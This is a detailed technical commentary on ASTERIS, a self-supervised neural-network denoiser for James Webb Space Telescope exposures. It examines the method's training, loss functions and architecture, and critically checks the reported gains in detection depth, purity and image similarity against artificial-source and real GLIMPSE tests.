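Training requires at least 16 exposures of the same field, from which the team draws eight as the input and eight as the target. Both sets show the same sky with different noise, so the network can learn without clean images. Sixteen exposures allow 12,870 choices of the eight inputs, and the program makes a new random choice for every patch before each pass through the data. It also rotates and flips the patches to add variety, and subtracts the median of each pair so that slow changes in the background do not dominate.

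The training data come from the GLIMPSE survey, the two observing programmes that make up the JADES Origins Field, and a survey of the Hubble Ultra Deep Field through medium-width filters. The F277W images of the Origins Field have only 15 exposures, fewer than the required minimum.

The team separated training data from test data mostly by detector. In F115W, for example, the network trained on GLIMPSE images from five of the eight short-wavelength detectors, and the team used the other three for tests. According to the final text in *Science*, Guo (2026), the model in the tests with artificial sources learned from "four other observing programs". This is misleading because GLIMPSE supplied both the test images and part of the training data. The test detectors recorded different parts of the sky, so the network had not trained on the test images, but it had trained on images from the same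 camera, filter and survey.

For the Origins Field, however, the team trained the network on exposures of the same field they later searched for early galaxies. This is common in self-supervised denoising, which uses no correct answers that could leak into the result. But a network that memorised parts of the field could reproduce chance fluctuations from exposures other than the eight it was given. The random redrawing and the large number of patches make this less likely, but tests on other detectors cannot rule it out.

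The team cut the data into 60,000 pairs of patches, with each patch 8 exposures deep and 128 by 128 pixels, or about 5 arcseconds on a side. Each epoch, or pass through all the pairs, took about 5,000 steps of 12 pairs each. Training converged within 10 epochs, which took about 26 hours on four Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each.

NIRCam needs two such models, one for filters below 2.5 micrometres and one for longer wavelengths, because the two sets of detectors behave differently. Guo and colleagues found that the trained models worked across several Webb programmes with different exposure times. The Subaru images needed a separate model.

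Running the trained network takes much less computing time. On the same four processors, it turns eight exposures of 1,650 by 1,650 pixels into one image in 18.1 seconds. At that rate, the whole JADES Origins Field, with about 20 million pixels in each of 14 filters, would take roughly half an hour.

### The two losses

The network produces eight cleaned frames, and their average is the denoised image. During training, one part of the loss function judges the average and the other judges the separate frames. With M = 8 exposures, the supplement to the paper defines them as

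average loss = ‖(1/M)·ΣXᵢ − (1/M)·ΣYᵢ‖²

frame loss = (1/M)·Σ‖Xᵢ − Yᵢ‖₁

total loss = average loss + k·(frame loss), with k = 0.125.

The first formula adds up the squared differences over all pixels, and the second adds up the absolute differences. Yᵢ is the i-th target exposure. The supplement defines Xᵢ as the i-th input exposure, but this cannot be right, because the inputs and targets are fixed and training the network could not change the loss. In the caption to the main paper's diagram, both losses correctly compare the network's output with the targets. *A Deep Learning-Based Method for Enhancing the Signal-to-Noise Ratio* describes the losses the same way and weights them in the same ratio, 0.125 to 1. It describes the frame loss as a "smooth" variant of absolute error, which squares small differences, so the working program may differ slightly from the printed formula.

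For example, suppose the network outputs 0.5 for a pixel in all eight frames, and the normalised targets are 1.3, −0.6, 0.4, 0.9, −1.2, 2.7, 0.2 and 1.9. The targets average 0.7, so the average loss is (0.5 − 0.7)², or 0.04. The absolute differences between the outputs and the targets average 1.0, which is the frame loss. The total loss is 0.04 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.165.

Squared error trains a network to predict the mean, and absolute error trains it to predict the median. The average loss therefore reduces the remaining noise in the final image, which, according to Guo and colleagues, helps the detection software find more real sources. The frame loss limits false detections by making odd values in single exposures, such as a weak cosmic ray just under the threshold, less influential.

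The team describes k = 0.125 as an empirical choice, but the value also makes sense because it would make the two loss terms nearly equal for a perfect network. After normalisation, the noise in each exposure has a standard deviation of about 1. The mean of eight noisy targets is itself noisy, so even a perfect network would have an average loss of 1/8, or 0.125, per pixel. For bell-curve noise, the network's frame loss would be 0.80, which k reduces to 0.10.

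These losses explain another slogan in the publicity, "inter-frame median, intra-frame average". The Chinese original in Deng's report, 分时中位,全时平均, means roughly "median at each time, average over all times". This fits the two losses, since the frame loss treats each exposure separately and favours the median, while the average loss combines all eight. The English version in Tsinghua University's release is a poor translation because the average is taken across frames, not within one. Readers could also mistake "inter-frame median" for the median that the pipeline takes of the bright pixels.

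### Inside the network

A plain convolutional network has layers of small filters. In ASTERIS, a filter takes a block of 3 by 3 by 3 neighbouring values, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. Each layer applies many filters, and each filter's output forms a channel, a map of where some pattern occurs, such as a small round spot or a horizontal edge. Such a network is limited for this task because one layer connects only adjacent pixels, so linking the two ends of a stripe takes many layers, and because the filters stay the same whatever the image contains.

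ASTERIS uses a U-Net, a design from medical imaging. The first half of the network reduces the resolution in steps, and the second half restores it. After three halvings, for instance, each pixel is as wide as eight original pixels, so a filter three pixels wide covers 24 original pixels, or almost an arcsecond. The network can then compare a source with its wider surroundings with little extra computation. Connections between the halves preserve fine detail that the reduction would otherwise lose. The U-Net in ASTERIS is three-dimensional, so its filters also combine values from different exposures.

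Its attention blocks come from Restormer, a network for restoring photographs that appeared in 2022. In most transformers, attention compares every position in the input with every other. A training patch has 8 × 128 × 128 = 131,072 positions, which would require about 17 billion comparisons. Restormer compares channels instead. If C is the number of channels and N the number of positions, the network calculates three tables of size C × N from its input, usually called Q, K and V. It then computes

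A = softmax(Q·Kᵀ/α) and output = A·V.

The table A has only C × C entries, or 2,304 for 48 channels. Each entry measures how closely two channels match across the whole patch. The scaling factor α is learned. Softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1, so every new channel is a weighted mixture of the old ones.

Channel attention has an advantage over a plain convolutional network because its mixture of channels depends on the whole patch. If one channel responds to horizontal stripes and the patch is full of them, the network can change how it processes every pixel there. But the same weights apply everywhere in the patch, so channel attention cannot directly compare one smudge with another.

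The paper's name for this block, "multi-deconvolved-head-transposed-attention", could mislead astronomers, who use "deconvolution" for sharpening a blurred image. The block does not undo the telescope's blur. In Restormer, the corresponding abbreviation "Dconv" means depth-wise convolution, which filters each channel separately.

A gate follows each attention block. The network makes two versions of its features, passes one through a function that brings many values close to zero, and multiplies the two. A feature of strength 0.8 with a gate value of 0.05 shrinks to 0.04 and has almost no effect on later layers. A plain convolutional network can also suppress weak responses, but a gate can suppress a strong one when other features suggest it is noise. Guo and colleagues included gates because bright, extended sky light dominates the faint sources in these images.

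The last addition is a separate attention block near the output, which gathers information from all positions and exposures before the network averages its frames. A plain convolutional network would have only local filters at this stage.

These are reasonable designs for noise that extends over many pixels, but the paper reports no version of ASTERIS without channel attention, gates or the final block, so it does not show how much each one contributes. The main method compared with ASTERIS, a Noise2Noise network that works on a single stacked image, also uses the Restormer design, so ASTERIS's lead over it cannot come simply from having channel attention and gates. The lead more likely comes from some combination of the separate exposures, the two losses, the 3σ split and the final block.

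### Which choices made a difference

Guo and colleagues tested the loss function and the threshold using artificial stars. They measured completeness (the share of artificial stars that the detection software finds), purity (the share of detections that are real) and the F-score, which combines the two. They trained networks with the average loss alone, with the frame loss alone, and with both losses, setting k to one-tenth of its chosen value, the chosen value itself and ten times that value. The three mixtures had similar F-scores, and all of them beat either loss alone.

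The threshold had a larger effect. Without a split, both completeness and purity fell severely, because bright pixels dominate the squared error. A 1% error in a pixel at 1,000σ adds 100 to the loss, while completely missing a source at 0.5σ adds 0.25, so training concentrates on the bright pixel.

The team tried to solve this with the Poisson loss, which is designed for photon counts. If ĝ is the predicted count and g the target, the slope of this loss is (ĝ − g)/ĝ. An error of 10 counts produces a slope of 0.1 when the prediction is 100, but only 0.001 when it is 10,000. This reduces the weight of bright pixels without removing them. Weighting the ordinary losses by flux had a similar effect. Both methods helped, but neither worked as well as the split at 3σ.

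| Treatment of bright pixels | Chance that a reading of empty sky exceeds the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No split | No threshold | Completeness and purity much worse |
| No split, Poisson loss | No threshold | Better than no split, worse than 3σ |
| Split at 2σ | 2.3% | More outliers in the denoised image |
| Split at 3σ | 0.13% | Best overall |
| Split at 5σ | 0.00003% | Slightly lower purity than 3σ |

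The chances in the table, which assume bell-curve noise, help explain the poor result at 2σ. With eight exposures, about 17% of empty-sky pixels would have at least one reading above 2σ, compared with 1% for 3σ, so many noisy values bypass the network at 2σ. Guo and colleagues found the problem mainly in bright regions, where an even larger share of pixels crosses the threshold.

The team compared these designs using the same kind of test it later used to measure ASTERIS's gain. Picking the best of several versions on a test tends to overstate that version's performance slightly. This bias should be small for k, since varying it over a hundredfold range made little difference, and the paper compares only a few thresholds.

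The order of the exposures was another possible weakness, because convolutional filters treat the first and second exposures as neighbours and the first and eighth as distant, although the numbering is arbitrary. Guo and colleagues shuffled the same eight exposures in five ways and found almost identical numbers of true and false detections at every magnitude. They also subtracted two denoised versions of a real image from each other to check for differences. Drawing exposures at random during training probably helps, because the network never has a fixed order to learn.

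### How many exposures it needs

ASTERIS accepts only an even number of exposures, probably because its U-Net halves the exposure axis as well as the image. The team chose eight because deep Webb surveys typically take exposures at nine slightly different positions, and because using more would take more memory and time.

A second version takes four exposures, for wide surveys that spend less time on each field. At 90% completeness, it detects sources 0.7 magnitudes fainter (a factor of 1.9 in flux) than co-addition does, compared with 1.0 magnitude for the eight-exposure version. Guo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to four exposures containing less information. A stack of four is also 0.38 magnitudes shallower than a stack of eight. If the team measured each gain against a stack of the same exposures, the four-exposure version is almost 0.7 magnitudes shallower overall than the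 eight-exposure version.

When a survey has more exposures than the network accepts, astronomers can average them in groups first. Twenty-four exposures make eight groups of three, and the 168 exposures of GLIMPSE make eight groups of 21. The groups can differ in size but should have similar depths. The team ran the four-exposure version on seven exposures and the eight-exposure version on 21, which could form five groups of three and three of two. A group of two has 22% more noise than a group of three, so the inputs are slightly less alike than in training.

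Grouping also changes which pixels reach the network. Averaging 21 exposures divides independent noise by 4.6, so the 3σ threshold falls by the same factor, or about 1.65 magnitudes. Parts of a galaxy that the network would process in single exposures then bypass it. Averaging has already made those parts clear, so the network can process fainter ones.

A survey with too few exposures can't make up the number by copying some of them, because the team's tests showed that duplicates create false sources. An astronomer with five exposures, for example, would have to average two of them and use the four-exposure version. Neither version covers a field with fewer than four independent exposures.

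## How much deeper ASTERIS sees in tests with artificial sources

Nobody knows exactly what a deep image contains, so a longer list of detected faint objects could include more real galaxies or just more noise. To test a method, astronomers add artificial sources of known position and brightness, called mock sources, to real exposures and count how many the detection software recovers. Guo and colleagues used 50,000 mock sources to measure the gain of about one magnitude that they report for ASTERIS.

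### Completeness, purity and the F-score

Completeness is the share of mock sources that the software finds, and purity is the share of its detections that are mock sources and not noise. Lowering the detection threshold usually raises completeness but reduces purity, because the software picks up more faint sources and more noise.

Suppose an image contains 100 mock sources and the software reports 90 detections, 72 of which match a mock source. Completeness is 72/100, or 72%, and purity is 72/90, or 80%. The F-score combines the two:

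F = 2 · completeness · purity / (completeness + purity).

The F-score here is 2 × 0.72 × 0.80 / 1.52, or 0.76. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A program that found every source but had a purity of 1% would score 0.02, although the ordinary average would be about 0.5.

The paper's supplement defines purity the wrong way round, as false detections divided by all detections. In the example, that would give 20%, and a catalogue with no mistakes would score zero. The final *Science* text (Guo) uses the usual definition, and the reported results make sense only with that definition.

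Purity also depends on how many sources there are to find. If an image yields 90 true detections and 10 false ones, its purity is 90%. With a tenth as many sources and the same noise, it would yield 9 true detections and 10 false ones, for a purity of 47%. A purity measured with mock sources therefore applies only to objects about as common as the mock sources.

### How the test works

The test used 168 GLIMPSE exposures in the F115W filter, all from one of NIRCam's detectors. The team picked a region of 128 by 128 pixels, about 5 arcseconds on a side, where the software had found no sources. They then drew eight exposures of that region at random, added 25 mock sources and repeated the process 2,000 times. They processed each set of eight both with ASTERIS, including the split at 3σ, and with ordinary co-addition with outlier rejection.

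The mock sources are all points of light, blurred as a computer model of Webb's optics predicts. They range from magnitude 27.5 to 31.5, a factor of 40 in brightness, and the number at each magnitude follows a curve the team fitted to real counts from the JADES Origins Field.

The team ran Source Extractor, a standard detection program, with the same settings for every method. A detection needed at least eight connected pixels above 0.5σ. It counted as true if it lay within one pixel (0.04 arcseconds) of a mock source, and as false otherwise.

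The network had not trained on these exposures. It had trained on the same detector's F115W images of the JADES Origins Field and its GLIMPSE images through three other filters. Those GLIMPSE images probably show much the same patch of sky as the test exposures, but this overlap could not help the network find the mock sources, which exist only in the test.

### The measured gains

The team compared the magnitudes at which each method's completeness, purity or F-score falls to 90%. The figures below are in magnitudes. Asterisks mark figures calculated by subtracting one reported gain from another.

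| Standard | Noise2Noise over co-addition | ASTERIS over co-addition | ASTERIS over Noise2Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% completeness | 0.1 | about 1.0 | about 0.9* |
| 90% purity | more than 0.5* | more than 1.5 | 1.0 |
| F-score of 0.9 | about 0.3* | about 1.7 | 1.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a gain of 1.0 magnitude for "90% completeness and purity". Deng reports the two separately, as 1.0 magnitude for completeness and 1.6 magnitudes for purity, so the abstract understates the gain in purity.

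The F-score improves by more than either completeness or purity, the two measures it combines. This can happen because, for any one method, the F-score falls to 0.9 somewhere between the magnitude where completeness falls to 90% and the magnitude where purity does. If that point is near the brighter end of the range for co-addition and near the fainter end for ASTERIS, the F-score gain can exceed both of the other gains.

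Noise2Noise made the background smoother and the visible sources clearer, but revealed few new ones. When the team measured each source's signal-to-noise ratio in a circle with a radius of 0.14 arcseconds, Noise2Noise clearly improved on co-addition, and ASTERIS improved on Noise2Noise. Yet Noise2Noise moved the completeness limit by only 0.1 magnitudes. Because a method can reduce noise without finding many more sources, this result supports the team's decision to judge methods by detections. Vaheb and colleagues do the same, using rates of correct detections and false alarms. They warn that good results on these tests do not make denoised images suitable for precise measurements of brightness or shape.

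A second test used a larger and more complicated part of the GLIMPSE field, with the bright sources masked, and Guo and colleagues describe the improvements as similar. The main test covers only one very small and unusually empty patch of sky, so the second result makes it less likely that the gain is limited to that patch. However, both tests use the same survey and filter.

### Older denoising methods

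The team also tried four other methods:

- **Gaussian smoothing** replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.
- **BM3D** searches an image for patches that look alike, groups them and suppresses whatever they do not share.
- **BM4D** does the same with small blocks that extend across several exposures.
- **Neighbor2Neighbor** is the single-image method that trains a network on pairs of smaller images made of adjacent pixels.

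ASTERIS produced less background noise and more true detections than the other methods. The team plotted F-scores for all of them, but the paper's text gives numbers only for Noise2Noise.

The team's smoothing used a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel, which reduces independent noise in each pixel by a factor of about 3.5. But it would widen the core of a star in F115W from 0.036 arcseconds to about 0.10, so close pairs of sources would merge.

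The comparison with BM3D and BM4D is harder to judge because their results depend on a noise level that the user enters, and the paper lists one value for each without explaining the choice. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that BM3D performed well on real Webb data in *FiDeR*, a paper on a method that sharpens an image and then blurs it again. They denoised nine single NIRCam exposures and compared each with the average of the other eight. In the faint outskirts of a bright star, BM3D reduced the typical error from 8.6 to 5.6 counts, the best result of the seven methods they tried, but it left the error in the star's core almost unchanged.

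In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the ranking of methods also depended on the measure used. With the brighter of two backgrounds, a simple 3 by 3 average had a smaller pixel error than BM3D, but it blurred the stars and scored lower on structural similarity. Their simulations did not test ASTERIS or count detections of very faint sources, so the results do not contradict the ASTERIS team's ranking.

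### Whether stars keep their shape

A denoiser that blurs or sharpens stars would distort measurements of size and brightness. Guo and colleagues extracted the point spread function from each method's output and averaged it in rings around the centre to get a curve of brightness against radius. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare these curves with the one from co-addition.

This test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. The p-value was 0.9 for ASTERIS. For Noise2Noise it was below 0.05, which the team interprets as a loss of resolution.

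A p-value of 0.9 means that the test detected no difference, not that the two shapes are equal or that there is a 90% chance that they are. With few data points, the test misses even large differences. If each curve had 20 points, the cumulative distributions would have to differ by more than 0.4 before p fell below 0.05. The paper does not give the number of points. The test also assumes that the values are independent random draws, but neighbouring points on a smooth curve are closely related, so neither p-value can be taken literally.

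The poor result for Noise2Noise shows that the test can detect some blurring, which makes the result for ASTERIS slightly more convincing. A better check would measure how much the width of a star changes, with an uncertainty, for bright and faint stars separately. Wang and colleagues did this for their own method and found that bright stars kept almost exactly the same width, while some groups of fainter stars became wider by several tenths of a percent. Wang and colleagues add that width alone does not describe a star's outskirts or any asymmetry. Averaging in rings also hides asymmetry.

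Separating bright from faint stars is especially important when testing ASTERIS, because bright pixels bypass the network and so the centres of bright stars keep their shape whatever the network does. The team extracted the point spread function with software that normally relies on bright, well-measured stars. If it did so here, the test provides little evidence about the faint sources that ASTERIS is meant to reveal.

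### Whether sources keep their brightness

To test brightness measurements, the team measured the light at the known position of every mock source, whether or not the software had detected it. This avoids a common bias in which sources found near the detection limit look too bright on average, because those that coincide with an upward noise fluctuation are more likely to be detected.

Guo and colleagues found no systematic error in the ASTERIS images and "slightly improved" precision for faint sources. The lack of systematic error is reassuring because a network trained to minimise squared error tends to make uncertain sources too faint. But as with the p-value, finding no error is weaker evidence than showing that any error is below a stated limit.

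If denoising eight exposures were as good as taking 6.3 times as many, the random errors in brightness would shrink by a factor of 2.5, which is much more than the slight improvement in the second result. ASTERIS therefore seems to help much more with finding faint sources than with measuring their brightness.

*The PAU Survey* (2026) tested a self-supervised denoiser on galaxies observed through narrow filters. The denoised galaxies looked clearer and more consistent between exposures, but the study warns that visual inspection cannot establish whether brightness is accurate near the catalogue's limit. It relied instead on measured fluxes and the agreement between repeated exposures. GLIMPSE has enough exposures to check ASTERIS the same way. Two separate sets of eight exposures should give the same brightness for a source, within the stated errors.

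### The 2,000 backgrounds overlap

Guo and colleagues say that drawing exposures at random makes the 2,000 backgrounds statistically independent. They put the number of possible combinations at about 6 × 10¹⁵. The number of ways to choose 8 exposures from 168 is actually

168! / (8! · 160!) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³,

which is about 450 times smaller. The mistake has no effect on the results, since either number is vastly larger than 2,000.

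The number of combinations is also misleading, because different combinations can share exposures. The 2,000 backgrounds use 16,000 exposures in total, counting repeats, so each of the 168 exposures appears about 95 times on average. About a third of all pairs of backgrounds share at least one exposure. Without reusing exposures, the team could have made only 21 backgrounds.

The overlap is less serious than it sounds, because the mock sources land in different places each time. The region has room for about 430 separate measuring circles, which multiplied by 21 gives roughly 9,000 separate samples of noise. That is far fewer than the number of mock sources, but enough for this purpose. With 500 independent samples in a brightness range, a completeness of 90% has a random error of about 1.3 percentage points. The overlap makes the results look more certain than they are, but it cannot account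 for a gain of a whole magnitude.

A bigger weakness is that the test uses only one region, which covers 26 square arcseconds, less than a thousandth of the area of the JADES Origins Field. Any fixed bump in the sky background appears in all 2,000 backgrounds, and so does any real galaxy too faint for the team to notice when it chose the region. If ASTERIS found such a galaxy, the test would count it as a false detection every time, so the purity of ASTERIS could be slightly better than reported.

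### How far the gain depends on the settings

The team chose a very low detection threshold, 0.5σ, to find as many sources as possible. In bell-curve noise, 31% of pixels exceed 0.5σ by chance, or about 5,000 pixels in each test image. Groups of eight connected pixels are then common unless the noise is smooth or the software filters the image first. A chance group can merge with a mock source and move its apparent centre by more than a pixel. The test then counts both a missed source and a false detection.

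Astronomers would normally use a higher threshold. The team used 1.3σ when it searched the JADES Origins Field. A later search of the GLIMPSE field with ASTERIS, described in *A Strongly Lensed Ultra-faint Arc at z ≈ 10* (2026), started at 85σ and lowered the threshold in steps to 1.5σ. Only about 7% of noise pixels exceed 1.5σ.

Using the same settings for every method may not be fair, because the best threshold for a denoised image may be a poor one for a co-added image. It is hard to predict which method a higher threshold would favour. It would remove many false detections from the co-added image, which should reduce ASTERIS's advantage in purity, but it would also lose some real sources, which could increase ASTERIS's advantage in completeness. The fairest comparison would adjust the threshold for each method until all had the same purity, and then compare completeness. It would also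 let co-addition use a detection filter shaped like the point spread function, which is the best simple way to find a faint star in independent noise. The paper doesn't report a comparison at equal purity or results for co-addition with this filter.

Using point sources makes the test easier, because light from a galaxy covers more pixels and so is mixed with more noise. If a galaxy's image is twice as wide as a star's, it covers four times the area and contains twice the noise, so the galaxy must be 0.75 magnitudes brighter to stand out equally well. This applies to both methods and need not change the gap between them. But a network may be better at recognising the familiar shape of a star than the varied shapes of galaxies, and the main test cannot measure this difference. Point sources are still a reasonable first approximation, because many early galaxies are compact.

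The mock sources are also perfectly aligned, because the team added them after shifting the exposures onto a common grid. Real sources still have small alignment errors, which may reduce the network's advantage, as the star-sensor study suggests.

Results from the JADES Origins Field are less impressive than those from the main test. The team added mock galaxies of various sizes to crowded images of the field, and completeness never rose above about 78%, mainly because sources overlapped. The 5σ depth, which earlier work put between 30.3 and 30.8 magnitudes depending on the filter, improved to between 30.9 and 31.6, a gain of 0.6 magnitudes at the low end of the range and 0.8 at the high end. These figures do not contradict the gain of 1.0 magnitude, because 5σ depth and completeness are different measures, but they suggest that astronomers should not assume the same gain in every field.

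### What one magnitude is worth

A gain of m magnitudes means detecting sources 10^(0.4m) times fainter. Ordinary co-addition would need 10^(0.8m) times the exposure to match it. A mirror 10^(0.2m) times wider would also match it, provided that only diffraction limits the telescope's sharpness. The last column of the table applies this to a telescope 6.4 metres across.

| Gain in magnitudes | Where the figure comes from | Times fainter | Times the exposure | Equivalent mirror |
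|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Noise2Noise, completeness | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.7 m |
| 0.7 | Four-exposure ASTERIS, completeness | 1.9 | 3.6 | 8.8 m |
| 1.0 | ASTERIS, completeness | 2.5 | 6.3 | 10.1 m |
| 1.7 | ASTERIS, F-score | 4.8 | 23 | 14.0 m |

Seeing one magnitude deeper requires a mirror 1.58 times wider. Hua gives a figure of nearly 10 metres, and CGTN (2026), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, gives an increase from about 6 metres to nearly 10. Both are about right, since 6 × 1.58 is 9.5. Tsinghua University's English press release doesn't compare mirror sizes and says only that Webb can detect objects 2.5 times fainter.

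The equivalent mirror size depends heavily on the measure used. Judged by F-score, ASTERIS's improvement would be equivalent to widening Webb's mirror to 14 metres. Noise2Noise would add only 30 centimetres. The size also depends on whether a wider mirror is assumed to sharpen the image by reducing diffraction. If it only collected more light, the mirror would have to be 2.5 times wider, or about 16 metres across, to gain one magnitude.

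Hua and Deng also report that ASTERIS raises Webb's efficiency at collecting photons by nearly an order of magnitude. The closest matching figure is the factor of 6.3 in exposure time, which is well below ten. The software collects no photons, so this claim is also a comparison with a longer observation, and it describes the same gain as the comparison with a larger mirror. A 10-metre telescope would collect only about 2.5 times as many photons as Webb in the same time, and the rest of its gain would come from sharper images.

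A real 10-metre telescope would also measure a faint source's brightness about 2.5 times more precisely than Webb, whereas ASTERIS improves the precision only slightly. The comparison is therefore fair for detecting isolated points of light in this test, but not for measuring their brightness.

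## Tests on real images from Webb and Subaru

Real images contain extended galaxies, crowded groups and diffuse light as well as isolated points like the artificial stars. To test ASTERIS on these, Guo and colleagues ran it on eight exposures from the GLIMPSE survey and compared the result with an ordinary co-addition of all 168, which served as the reference.

### Eight exposures against 168

Each exposure in the F115W filter lasts 837.5 seconds, so eight total 1.9 hours. The full set totals 39.1 hours, and *JWST's GLIMPSE* (Atek, Chisholm and colleagues, 2025) gives its 5σ depth as magnitude 30.87. By the square-root law, eight exposures should reach about 29.2. If ASTERIS gained a full magnitude, as it did with artificial sources, it would reach 30.2, which is still well short of the reference and would leave many of its sources undetected.

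The survey took exactly 168 exposures in this filter, so the reference includes the eight test exposures, which make up about 5% of its data. A chance fluctuation 5σ high in the stack of eight would appear in the reference at about 1σ, which makes false matches slightly more likely for both methods. Leaving the eight out of the reference would have barely reduced its depth.

For each filter, the team left data from certain detectors out of training. NIRCam has ten detectors, five in each of the two copies of the camera, which are labeled A and B. In each copy, detectors 1 to 4 record short wavelengths and detector 5 records long ones.

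| Filter | GLIMPSE detectors used for training | Detectors held out for testing | What the team examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| F090W | A2–A4, B1–B4 | A1 | A spiral galaxy |
| F115W | A1, A2, A4, B1, B4 | A3, B2, B3 | A crowded field and a lensed arc |
| F444W | B5 | A5 | A group of diffuse galaxies |

This keeps the test exposures out of the training data, but the galaxies in them still appear there. The network trained on images from A3, B2 and B3 through other filters, including F090W and F150W, and those images show nearly the same patches of sky. The same is true of A1 and A5. This overlap could matter here, unlike in the test with artificial sources, because a network that had memorised a galaxy's position in one filter could in principle reproduce it in another. The large number of training patches makes that unlikely, but testing on a field that was absent from the training data in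 every filter would have ruled it out.

### The crowded field

For the main comparison, the team chose a crowded area near a bright source, where uneven background light makes faint objects hard to find. They ran Source Extractor with the same settings on every image. It found 168 sources in the reference, which is coincidentally the same as the number of exposures. Ordinary co-addition of eight exposures recovered 50 of them (30%), and ASTERIS recovered 93 (55%). In the final *Science* text, Guo gives slightly different counts, with 169 sources in the reference and 97 (57%) recovered by ASTERIS.

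ASTERIS nearly doubled the number of recovered sources, but it missed 75 of the 168. The paper does not describe the missed sources. Most are probably fainter than ASTERIS can reach with eight exposures, and others may lie too close to a neighbour for the software to separate.

These counts allow a rough check on the one-magnitude gain. Going from eight exposures to 168 adds 1.65 magnitudes of depth and multiplies the number of sources by 3.4. If the number of sources grows by a constant factor per magnitude, the increase from 50 to 93 corresponds to 0.85 magnitudes, and the increase from 50 to 97 to 0.9. ASTERIS would then have found about as many sources in eight exposures as co-addition would in 40. This estimate comes from one small field, but it is close to the result with artificial stars.

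This check measures only completeness. Guo and colleagues do not report how many of ASTERIS's detections in the eight exposures had no counterpart in the reference, so readers cannot calculate its purity in this field. They say they verified that the matched sources are real, but most false sources would be among the unmatched ones.

They also report that ASTERIS preserved the brightness of the matched sources. Their plot compares the ASTERIS brightness values with those from co-adding the same eight exposures. If noise made a source look too bright in those exposures, both methods could give the same wrong value. Comparing the ASTERIS values with those from the 168-exposure image would have been a stronger test.

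### Errors in the reference

Guo and colleagues call the 168-exposure image the "ground truth", but it also has errors. Some come from flat-fielding, the step that corrects for differences in sensitivity between pixels. Atek and colleagues, who ran the GLIMPSE survey, found that Webb's standard correction left correlated noise in their images and created many false sources. They built a better correction from all public NIRCam images, and it improved the depth by up to 0.2 magnitudes at short wavelengths and 0.5 at long ones.

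The survey's observing pattern explains why stacking did not remove these errors. The telescope used six widely spaced positions, with four slightly different pointings at each position and seven exposures at each pointing, for a total of 168 exposures. A faulty correction for one small group of pixels therefore affects nearly the same patch of sky 28 times. Stacking reduces random noise by a factor of √168, or 13, but it reduces this error only by about √6, or 2.4. The problem is worst near the edges of the image, where fewer of the six positions overlap.

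The ASTERIS team used Webb's standard software and does not mention an improved flat-field correction, so its reference probably contains some of these false sources. Some of the 75 "missed" sources may therefore not exist, in which case ASTERIS's score should be higher. But if a flat-field error also appears in several of the eight exposures, ASTERIS could keep it and it would count as a success, making the score too high.

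### The 229 sources in the full set

The team then ran ASTERIS on all 168 exposures, averaged in eight groups of 21. Source Extractor found 229 sources in the result, about 60 more than in the ordinary co-addition of the same data. Guo and colleagues conclude that ASTERIS can find additional sources in existing observations.

This conclusion is less well supported than the result from eight exposures, because there is no deeper image of the field to check the extra sources against. Hubble's images of the cluster reach only about magnitude 29, and another Webb programme that observed it reached at most the same depth. An ordinary stack one magnitude deeper than the reference would need 6.3 times as much exposure, or nearly 250 hours in this one filter.

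The number of extra sources is also uncertain, because the paper gives the total of 229 but not how many of the 168 reference sources are among them. If ASTERIS missed ten of the 168, for example, it must have added about 70 others.

Flat-field errors are a greater concern here than in the test with eight exposures. Unless the team grouped the exposures by telescope position, each group of 21 mixes the same six positions and so has similar errors. Averaging each group reduces its random noise but leaves the shared errors nearly as strong. The network relies on agreement between its inputs to identify real sources, so it could preserve or even emphasise these errors. Many of the extra sources may well be real, since ASTERIS performed well where the team could check it, but this test cannot show how many.

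### Diffuse light and the similarity score

A galaxy's outer disk can emit a lot of light in total and still be invisible, because the light is spread over so many pixels that the signal in each one is weaker than the noise. Astronomers call such features low-surface-brightness. The team tested ASTERIS on the arms of a spiral galaxy and on a gravitationally lensed arc, the stretched image of a distant galaxy whose light has bent around a massive object on its way to Webb.

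To compare each image with its 168-exposure reference, the team used the structural similarity index (SSIM), a general measure of image quality from 2004. For two images x and y, the usual formula is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)] · [(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μ is an image's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two images, which is large when they are bright and faint in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The first factor compares average brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. Software normally calculates the index in many small windows and averages the results.

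For the spiral galaxy, the score rose from 0.37 with ordinary co-addition of eight exposures to 0.67 with ASTERIS. For the arc, it rose from 0.59 to 0.81. Guo and colleagues report similar improvements for a group of faint, diffuse galaxies but give no scores.

A simplified calculation helps to interpret these numbers. It assumes that the reference is perfect, both images have the same mean brightness and the constants are negligible. Some hypothetical images would then score as follows.

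| Image compared with a perfect reference | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Correct galaxy, with noise variance 3.4 times the galaxy's own variance | 0.37 |
| Correct galaxy, with noise variance equal to the galaxy's own | 0.67 |
| No noise, but the galaxy has only 40% of its true contrast | 0.69 |
| No noise, but the galaxy has only half its true contrast | 0.80 |
| No noise and no galaxy, only an even grey | 0 |

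The spiral's score of 0.67 could therefore come from an accurate but noisy image or from a smooth one whose arms are much too faint. Random noise averages out when astronomers measure a whole arm, but lost contrast would bias every measurement in the same direction. Tsinghua University warns that AI enhancement tends to over-smooth images, which can erase the faintest signals or distort the shapes of objects. SSIM is poor at detecting over-smoothing because removing noise can raise the score by more than fading the galaxy lowers it.

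The team also plotted brightness along a line through each object and compared it with the reference. This checks more directly for lost contrast, but the paper does not quantify the differences.

The score also depends on the region measured. For the spiral, the team used an enlarged region around the arms. For the arc, it used only the area inside a 3σ contour, so false light beside the arc would not have lowered the score. The two objects' scores are therefore not comparable. A score of 1 is also not a realistic target, because the reference is itself noisy. By the same simplified arithmetic, even a perfect image of the spiral would score only about 0.9.

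The results show that ASTERIS made both objects look much more like their deep images, which the test with artificial stars could not have shown for extended light. Guo and colleagues say SSIM measures how suitable an image is for studying the shapes of galaxies, but that claim is too strong for two examples and a general-purpose score.

### The Subaru test

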